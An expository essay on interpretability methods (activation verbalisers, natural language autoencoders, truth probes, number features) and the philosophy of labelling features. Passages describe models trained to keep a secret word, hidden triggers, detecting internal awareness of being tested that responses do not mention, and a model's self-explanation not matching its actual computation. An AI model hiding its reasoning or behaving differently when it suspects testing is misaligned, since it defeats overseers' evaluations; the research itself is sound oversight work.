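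$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, \mathbf{h}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This rewards the verbaliser for matching GPT's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the target model was instructed to talk like a pirate but didn't, GPT's answer would still be "like a pirate", and training would penalise a verbaliser that correctly reported otherwise, much as it penalised the reporter that disagreed with a mistaken teacher. Models usually follow such instructions, so most of the answers are probably right, but some may be wrong, so *LatentQA* is right to call the data "pseudo-labeled" in its abstract.

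Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Example of a question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction the model received |
| Classification | "Is this sentiment positive?" | An existing dataset of sorted texts |
| Context | Which tokens came before or after this? | The text itself |

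The datasets provide independent information about the texts, which is better than relying on GPT's expectations. But training still rewards the verbaliser for describing the text correctly, even when the network has misread it. If the network mistakes a sarcastic review for praise and the dataset labels the review "negative", training penalises a verbaliser that accurately reports the network's mistaken reading.

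To insert an activation vector **v**, the team adds it to the placeholder's own activations **h** after rescaling it to the same length:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

If **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, then inserting either (0, 2) or (0, 200) gives (3, 9), because the inserted vector is rescaled to length 5 before it is added. The oracle's description therefore can't depend on the inserted vector's original length. If a researcher inserts the direction of a single latent, the description can't depend on how strongly that latent is active, even though the name "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, fits its latent's strong activations much better than its weak ones.

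The team tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. An oracle that had not been trained on activations from these models named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. It often guessed wrong, and it stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

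### Reading the activation or recovering the text

A verbaliser could answer many questions about a text without revealing anything about how the network represents it. If it can reconstruct the sentence "I loved this film" from the activations, it can tell from the words alone that the sentiment is positive. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this possibility, known as text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate.

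The PersonaQA test, from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), asks for facts that aren't in the text the model reads. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, give it only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", and ask the verbaliser for Maria's favourite food. In the original test, verbalisers did little better than chance. In a new version by Karvonen and colleagues, accuracy on open models rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with it, and reached 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbalisers had learned from activations of the original models, not the fine-tuned ones, so they can't have known the facts beforehand. The open models could answer open-ended questions about these people over 80 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance when the same questions called for a yes or no. The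 verbalisers may therefore have scored low partly because the activations encoded the facts poorly.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) directly compared a verbaliser's descriptions with the text. One task was to infer a writer's native language, out of nine, from an essay in English. The model Qwen3-8B usually inferred such attributes more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. This would be hard to explain if the descriptions had merely repeated parts of the text. But the verbaliser is also a language model, so it may have worked out the writer's native language from cues in the activations that the original network never combined.

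Another precaution is to keep the question and the possible answers fixed while swapping the activations, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does for its own method of reading out concepts. If the answer stays the same after the swap, it probably came from the question. If it changes, it depends on the activations, though the method may still infer more than they contain.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

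Question-and-answer training needs someone to supply the answers. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser AV to describe an activation vector **h** in a few short passages, and a second model AR, the reconstructor, to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both are copies of the target model, although the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. If *z* is a description, training minimises the average of

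$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The team scales every vector to length 1. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that if the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance between the two vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The reward then depends only on direction.

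Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the autoencoder's average error by the error from always guessing the average vector, then subtract the result from 1. If the autoencoder's error is 0.15 and always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the fraction is 0.7.

Without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text stayed garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, which brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its earlier way of writing. The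 descriptions therefore start as imitations of Claude's guesses, and change only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be readable, or to have anything to do with what the activation means. As evidence that the descriptions do relate to that meaning, they cite tests where they knew what to look for, in which the descriptions became more informative. Some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

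### Shelf marks and scrambled dictionaries

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards descriptions for identifying a state, even if they don't explain it, much as a library's shelf mark lets a reader find a book without describing its contents. In their example, a state is described as becoming active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the description's score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction away from the target.

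They compare this to Saul Kripke's point that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre, though "metre" doesn't mean "the length of that stick". An autoencoder's description picks out the activation vector, which is a vehicle, and it can pick out the right vehicle while being wrong about the content.

Putnam's permutation argument applies here almost exactly. Let π be a rule that swaps words throughout a description, for example "bridge" for "ferry" and "ferry" for "bridge". Suppose that a new verbaliser applies π to everything the old one wrote, and that a new reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. Then for every activation vector

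$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(\mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})))\big) = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h}))$$

The two systems produce identical reconstructions and so get identical rewards, even though one of them calls every bridge a ferry. A reward based only on reconstruction therefore can't favor labels that name the right referent. The words' ordinary meanings have to come from the models' earlier training and from Claude's guesses.

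*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post about experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when nearly all its descriptions are about the wrong thing. The experimenters had Claude write deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs, and used them to prepare an autoencoder. After reconstruction training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as one that had started from sensible guesses. Its share of plausible statements rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent during this training, while the other autoencoder's share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. These figures may not carry over to Anthropic's autoencoders, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and even the sensible start gave mostly implausible statements.

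Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better.

### Invented detail

Anthropic's verbalisers often make false claims about the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim from a sample of descriptions and compare it with the text. Claims about a general theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

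The team then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that a real measure of truth would penalise all false claims equally, so the reconstructor must be measuring closeness. That doesn't seem to follow, since a false claim can be partly right. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still gets the country and the subject right. Their stronger evidence is that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, when it should have fallen if reconstruction favoured true claims.

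As with the sarcastic review, a claim that is false of the text can still accurately describe how the network interpreted it. If the network had mistaken the passage for part of that chronicle, a faithful description would name the chronicle, and Haiku would mark the claim as invented.

### Editing a description

Editing a description to change the network's behaviour is a better test of what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model was already planning its rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference between them to the model's activations. When the added vector was strong enough, the model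 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

A verbaliser that scrambled the meanings of words would probably fail this test. If it used "rabbit" for ferries and "mouse" for towers, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" should not produce a rhyme about a mouse. The team also found that shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meanings of the words rather than a private code.

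However, we can't tell from the edit whether the description is about an animal or a word. A poet looking for a rhyme needs the *word* "rabbit". The model might have represented only the word, even though the verbaliser's description also mentions a hungry animal and its carrots.

In another experiment, the team told Opus 4.6 in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common. The team took this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would follow if the state represented the instructions, or were just a disposition to give even numbers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team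 couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

### Being tested and seeming to be tested

Anthropic has used these descriptions to look for cases in which a model internally represents that it is being tested but its response doesn't mention it. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested. They also flagged two ordinary coding sessions, 4 per cent of the sample, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the team rewrote eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the share of responses flagged fell or stayed the same on all of them.

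The researchers know which conversations are tests, but they can't observe whether the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that represents artificial-looking prompts would have given the same results. The rewritten prompts don't rule this out, since they were still tests. The fall in measured awareness shows that the state follows the *signs* of a test. A belief based on evidence would do this, but so would a state that merely registered an exam-like style. A more informative experiment would use exam-like questions from real users, along with convincing evidence that the users are real. If the state disappeared, that would favour "being tested" over "artificial prompt".

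A label that gets the subject matter right still wouldn't show that the state is a belief. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and that the same proposition can be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition. A verbaliser can write "the model suspects a test", but training on reconstruction would reward that phrase equally if the model were only considering the possibility.

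### Injected concepts and self-report

Researchers can also ask a model about its own state in the middle of a conversation. In concept injection, they steer the model with the vector for a concept and ask whether it notices anything unusual. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that models can sometimes say that someone is steering them and describe the concept. Because the researchers know which vector they added and when, they can check the model's report.

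Such a record is also needed to check people's explanations. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment from 2005 in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs on some trials. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Only the record of the original choice showed that these fluent explanations were wrong.

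Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that the injection results show that models detect some change in their activations, but not that they have access to its content. Introspection is content-agnostic if it detects only a change, and content-sensitive if it also identifies which concept was added. Suppose an experimenter injects 50 different concepts once each, and a model notices a change on 30 trials but always says the concept is "apple". It has detected 60 per cent of the injections, but its reports carry no information about which concept was injected, even if "apple" is correct once. A model's reports show content-sensitive introspection only if they match the injected concepts more often than they would if the experimenter shuffled them among the trials.

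Even if the model's reports were more accurate than the shuffled ones, that wouldn't show it had noticed the injected concept, because adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about the rabbit experiment, where steering might just have made "mouse" more likely. In a stricter experiment, researchers could ask questions that the model can answer without using the word, such as whether the injected concept is something to eat, and balance them so that "yes" is right half the time.

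### What may not get into words

Descriptions may leave out information that the model can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers that researchers have trained into a model. Other methods can detect these triggers, but the model may be unable to describe them. Their own reconstructions leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Some of this could be information that the descriptions missed, and some may be noise.

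The loss also weights each part of the activation by its size, regardless of how much that part affects the model's behaviour. If a vector has length 1 and one of its perpendicular components has length 0.1, a reconstruction that omits this component and gets everything else right has a squared error of 0.01. The missing component could still determine whether the model tells the truth, but a verbaliser with limited space would lower the loss more by describing a larger component.

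### Another text to interpret

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, says that activations encode Claude's thoughts and, in its subtitle, that the method turns those thoughts into text. If this were literally true, an interpreter could learn what a feature refers to by reading the text. In his puzzle about Karl, David Lewis wanted to know the content of Karl's beliefs both as Karl could express it in his language and as we could express it in ours. A verbaliser gives us something like Karl's own statement. We would still have to decide what its words refer to and whether the statement is true of the state it describes.

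A verbaliser's words are easier to interpret than those of an unknown language, because a language model learned "bridge" from people who used it for bridges. The results with edited and translated descriptions suggest that the verbaliser still uses such words in roughly the usual way. When it writes "the Golden Gate Bridge", that is some evidence for the label. It is also more specific than a list of activating passages, because in English the name doesn't apply to the bridge in Lisbon.

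But a verbaliser is normally a copy of the network it describes, so it probably uses a copy of the same feature to process the word "bridge". If that feature doesn't distinguish the two bridges, the verbaliser probably won't either. A different model would help, although it was probably trained on much the same texts. Either way, the interpreter needs a map or a guidebook to find out which bridge is in the photograph.

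## Whether the access argument holds for features of numbers, truth and unfamiliar concepts

One can put Field's challenge to anyone who says that interpreters label features reliably. It would run as follows:

1. **Reliability.** Most of the labels that interpreters give to features are correct.
2. **No link.** What a feature refers to doesn't depend on its label, and nothing seems to connect the interpreter with the referent.
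3. **Demand for explanation.** If nobody could explain so extensive a match, that counts against the labels.

Benacerraf and Field were writing about mathematicians, so this is a reconstruction and not an argument that either of them gave.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise is weaker here than in mathematics. Almost everyone grants that mathematicians are mostly right about arithmetic, so Field had a striking match between beliefs and facts to explain. Nobody can say that feature labels in general are mostly right. The researchers who tried the DECODE tool thought that nearly half of one SAE's latents had no coherent pattern to describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise.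 They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. An interpreter who relies on this conjecture assumes some of the reliability that Field would want explained.

When we have good evidence that labels are reliable, it is usually because someone compared them with their referents, as with the annotated photographs of birds. But that comparison is itself a link, so the second premise fails in exactly the cases where we can be confident of the first. The argument has more force against an interpreter who applies a method that works for birds to features that nobody can check, because we can fairly ask why the method should work there too.

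The second premise also treats two connections as one: the interpreter's connection to the feature and the interpreter's connection to the referent. The connection to the feature is excellent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpreter to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will, although they add that this doesn't by itself bring understanding. The connection to the referent depends on what the referent is. *The Role of General Intelligence in Mathematical Reasoning* (2021) quotes the demand to explain how our beliefs about "remote entities" can match the facts so well, but the Golden Gate Bridge isn't remote. People saw it and wrote about it, the network was trained on their writing, and the interpreter can go and look at the same bridge. These connections explain why the label and the referent match.

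Mathematicians can reply to the access argument that 17 could not have failed to be prime. Interpreters can't use this reply, because a latent that refers to 17 might have referred to something else if training had gone differently. A label can therefore easily be false, even when it names a mathematical object, and the interpreter has to show that they would have discovered the mistake. Experiments can often show this. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent had been about ferries, pictures of ferries would have activated it and the interpreter would have written a different label. But the same experiments wouldn't have revealed that the latent was about mentions of the bridge rather than the bridge itself, because mentions of the bridge activate it either way.

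The access argument mostly fails for labels that name bridges. It is harder to dismiss if the label names a number, because numbers can't affect anyone, or if it names truth and the interpreter doesn't know which sentences are true. It is also harder to dismiss if the label names a concept that only the network has.

### Helices and clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three medium-sized language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number *a* are well described by nine quantities:

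$$a, \quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \text{ and } \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each of the four pairs gives the position of a hand on a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 16, 26 and 36 are all at 6. On the two-hour clock, all even numbers are in the same place. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole pattern a generalised helix.

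The models seem to add by turning the clock hands. For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-hour clock starts at 6 and moves forward nine hours, past the top to 5, the last digit of 95. The hand on the hundred-hour clock moves from 36 to 95. A model could instead add using only the quantity that grows steadily with the number, but GPT-J encodes that quantity noisily. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use the clocks because doing so makes their answers more accurate.

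To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers fitted it to the activations for the first number in a sum, then put the fitted version into a run on a sum that began with a different number. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this raised the score of the answer to the original sum by 7.21 at the best layer. The original activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no comparable effect. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The researchers also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third.

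Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. The last-digit feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal reference, which contains no visible sum, apparently because the year depended on adding the volume number to the year before the journal began.

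### Patterns that come from the text

Periodic patterns in a model's activations don't always show that it has learned something about numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat strongly at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They found the same intervals in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

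They also proved that a spike can exist without giving the network any usable way to sort numbers. A small version of their proof uses the numbers from 0 to 99 and gives each a one-dimensional code:

$$e(n) = r + Bm$$

Here *r* is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and *m* is half of *n*, rounded down. The size of the spike at interval 2 depends only on the gap between the average code for even numbers and the average for odd ones, which is 1 whatever the value of B. If B is 0.01, the even numbers have codes from 0 to 0.49 and the odd numbers from 1 to 1.49, so a cut-off at 0.75 separates them perfectly. If B is 1, the even numbers have codes from 0 to 49 and the odd numbers from 1 to 50, and no cut-off classifies more than 51 of the 100 numbers correctly.

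Trained networks differ in the same way. Linear probes on the number embeddings of a transformer (the usual design for language models) scored 96 at telling odd from even and 85 at finding the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on an LSTM, an older design, did no better than chance, although its spike at interval 10 was larger. The team also retrained the transformer on text in which they had replaced every number at random, keeping only how common each one was. The spikes remained, but the probes fell to chance. An interpreter who labelled a feature "last digit" because of its spike could therefore be describing only how often writers use each number.

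### Number, numeral or step in a calculation

If a feature passes these tests and an interpreter labels it "fourteen", it might refer to the number fourteen, to the numeral "14", or to the result of whatever addition the network is doing. An experiment with months helps to separate these possibilities. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 in the middle layers, and only later turn 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but the model does not seem to get its answer by moving six places round that circle.

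The evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from one question into another. When the team copied this part from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February". Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when copied into ordinary addition, so the activations at that stage represent the sum, not the month. The model had often computed the right sum even when its final answer was wrong, as with twenty months after October.

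The question contains no numeral for August, so the model isn't just responding to a written "8", which counts against the simplest version of the numeral reading. The clocks the model uses for months have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none of 12, and a period of 10 suits decimal notation. This doesn't seem enough to show that the features refer to decimal numerals, because notation can explain a feature's form without being what the feature refers to. The wheels of a car's odometer have ten positions because people write numbers in base ten, but the odometer still indicates how many miles the car has gone.

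A better test would separate the number from the numeral by using hexadecimal, a programming notation in which "14" stands for twenty and "E" stands for fourteen. If the feature is active on "E" and inactive on "14" in hexadecimal code, it follows the number. If it is active on "14" in both hexadecimal and decimal, it follows the numeral. The model would have to be good at hexadecimal, since otherwise a failure would be hard to interpret.

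A researcher can test whether the feature refers only to the result of an addition by looking for it in text that involves no addition, such as a sentence about fourteen sheep. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports a similar test, in which probes built from sine waves could recover the values of numbers in ordinary sentences about time, medicine and cooking, in six models from three families. This is evidence that models also use the periodic code outside sums, though it doesn't show that the same features are used in both cases. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, responds to a combination of two numbers, so "the step that adds a 6 to a 9" may be its most accurate label.

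None of these tests could show whether the feature refers to a number or to a set that can stand in for it, but the word "fourteen" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Plus and quus

A label such as "adds two numbers" makes a claim about infinitely many sums, and researchers can test only some of them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everything they have done fits addition, but it also fits a function Kripke called quus:

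$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if both are less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a person answers that 68 plus 57 is 125, a sceptic asks what fact about their past shows that they meant addition by "plus", which would make 125 right and 5 wrong.

Saying that the person was disposed to answer 125 doesn't help much, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. We can at least find out a network's dispositions by running it on longer sums. Barman and colleagues report that models get nearly all additions right when the numbers are no longer than those in their training, but fail abruptly beyond that length. They tried six remedies from earlier research, many of which extended the range, but none eliminated the abrupt failure.

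A strict dispositional theory would say that such a model represents a function like quus and computes it correctly. Barman and colleagues think a system that had learned the rule should get gradually worse as the numbers get longer, and they take the sudden collapse as a sign that the model has learned something narrower. That is plausible, but the failure could also come from how the model tracks the positions of digits, which greatly affects addition of long numbers. A child who loses their place in a long column of figures is still adding, and the same may be true of the model. But to call its answers mistakes, we need a standard of correct addition that doesn't come from the model.

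People share a standard for whether an answer is right. Kripke's reply to the sceptic was that an answer is right because it survives a community's practice of correction. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker takes part in this practice, while a model under test is only checked against a fixed list of answers. The interpreter takes part in it too. If two people disagree about 68 + 57, they can write out the steps and find the error, and if they disagree about whether a number is perfect, they can check a proof. *Mathematics and language* (2015) holds that we gain mathematical knowledge by following the norms of reasoning correctly, not by experiment and measurement. An interpreter can therefore determine which inputs involve fourteen, and when the network has miscalculated, without consulting the network.

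This doesn't answer Benacerraf, who wanted to know how the practice of proof connects us with numbers, if there are any. But an interpreter doesn't need that answer to use the label "fourteen". The label refers to whatever the ordinary word refers to, so it is enough to show that the same standard of correctness applies to the feature and the word. If there turned out to be no numbers, the label would be no worse off than the arithmetic in physics textbooks. *The Role of General Intelligence in Mathematical Reasoning* notes that psychologists have kept studying how infants and animals deal with numbers without waiting for philosophers to solve the access problem, and interpreters can do the same.

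One might object that correction gives the *interpreter* a standard, but the feature belongs to a network that takes no part in the practice of correction. To answer this, the interpreter needs a theory of content. Mandelkern and Linzen would appeal to the history of the words the network was trained on, and a teleosemanticist would appeal to the fact that training rewarded correct sums.

### Searching for truth without answers

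Some of the most useful labels would be "true" and "false". If researchers could find a direction that separates the sentences a network represents as true from those it represents as false, they could use it to detect when the network's output contradicts what it represents as true, or to learn facts that the network represents but they don't know. In the second case they couldn't train a probe on labeled examples as usual, because nobody could tell which examples were true.

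Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "no" (*x*⁻), and removes the average difference between the two groups, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes". A probe *p* then gives each version a probability, and training makes this loss small:

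$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

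Truth isn't the only property that behaves like this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the loss is equally happy with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others, and consider the probe

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero. Such a probe gets a perfect score without indicating which answers are true. It can arise in practice only if the property is easy to read from the activations, but many properties are. When the team added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the method tended to detect which word had been added. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it could detect that opinion.

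A detector of Alice's opinion is more worrying than a detector of "banana", because it is harder to distinguish from a detector of truth. Anyone would soon notice that the "banana" detector doesn't track truth, but a person's opinion about a film agrees with the facts much of the time.

### Truth, negation and common belief

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to sentences whose truth they already knew, using simple statements such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. Probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on another. Shifting the activations along the direction they found could also make a model treat a false statement as true, which is causal evidence, not just a correlation. But they acknowledged that, because they used only uncontroversial statements, they couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

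Levinstein and Herrmann made the same point in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They also found that earlier probes, including ones from contrast-consistent search, failed on simple variations such as adding "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that activations encode both whether a sentence is true and whether it would be true without any "not". The two match for ordinary sentences and are opposite for negated ones.

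| Sentence | *t* | *s* | *ts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, *t* and *ts* are equal, so a probe trained only on ordinary sentences may rely on either. If it relies on *ts*, it misclassifies every negated sentence. Training on both kinds of sentence solves the problem, so this is an example of a wrong label that more data can correct.

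"Commonly believed" is harder to rule out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four criteria for whether an internal state represents what a model believes. The state should be accurate where we know the answer, coherent across related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. No single criterion is enough. For example, many structures are roughly coherent, and a record of common belief would be fairly accurate. Uniformity matters most where we don't know the answer, because if a direction works the same way for geography, medicine and arithmetic, we have some reason to trust it in a new subject.

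Coherence can help more than one might expect, because common belief isn't always coherent. Suppose three people consider two claims:

| | First claim | Second claim | Both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most people may accept each of several claims but reject their conjunction. A feature that tracked majority opinion would then be active on each claim and inactive on the conjunction. In a feature that tracked truth, this pattern would always involve an error, because if the claims are all true, so is their conjunction. A researcher could look for topics where opinion is inconsistent in this way and check whether the candidate direction is inconsistent too, even without knowing whether the claims are true. But the test wouldn't rule out a feature that tracks what a good encyclopedia would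 say, since encyclopedias are mostly coherent.

Well-known misconceptions are another test. Most people with an opinion may think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the interpreter knows it isn't. A direction that sorts such claims correctly doesn't simply track popular opinion, but it might still track expert opinion, which is where the interpreter got the answer.

Arithmetic can distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks human opinion. Nobody has a view about the middle digit of the product of two particular eight-digit numbers until someone works it out. If a direction correctly classifies statements about such digits before the interpreter does the multiplication, the direction can't be tracking what people believe. The model would need to be capable of the calculation. Outside mathematics, a similar test could use sealed records, such as the results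 of an experiment that finished after the model's training. The model could then be right only by inference, so the test would show whether the direction follows the model's own conclusions when there is no human opinion to copy.

Even if the direction passes these tests, it might not track truth on questions nobody can check. The interpreter would be assuming that it tracks the same thing on those questions, but training could have produced a different pattern there, as with the reporter that learned to say what its teacher would say. Still, each test that a rival label fails leaves fewer explanations of the direction's success.

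A direction labelled "true" might represent a sentence as having the property of being true, or it might only mark that the network accepts the sentence. A person can believe that it is raining without thinking about truth. On the second reading, the feature doesn't refer to truth, and when a false sentence activates it, the network has a mistaken belief and the feature isn't a faulty truth detector. Chalmers distinguishes judgements that are active at a given time, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A probe on activations could at most find the judgements. Some philosophers also think that having a belief depends on how a system is disposed to act and doesn't require an internal representation, so *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both dispositions and representations. If belief does depend on dispositions,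 an interpreter who found a perfect truth direction would still have to check whether the model acts on it.

### What the grandmasters learned

The chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so it may have concepts that no player has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tried to extract some of these and teach them to people. They compared the sequence of moves that the program preferred in a position with sequences that it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction **v** in the activations such that

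$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^+ \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^-$$

for activations **z**⁺ from the preferred sequences and **z**⁻ from the rejected ones. They kept only directions that passed two further tests. Another version of the network had to improve by studying example positions, which suggested that the concept was teachable. And the direction had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which suggested that it was new.

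Four leading grandmasters then tried a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and tried a new set. All four did better on the second set. The concepts had no names, and nobody gave the players a definition.

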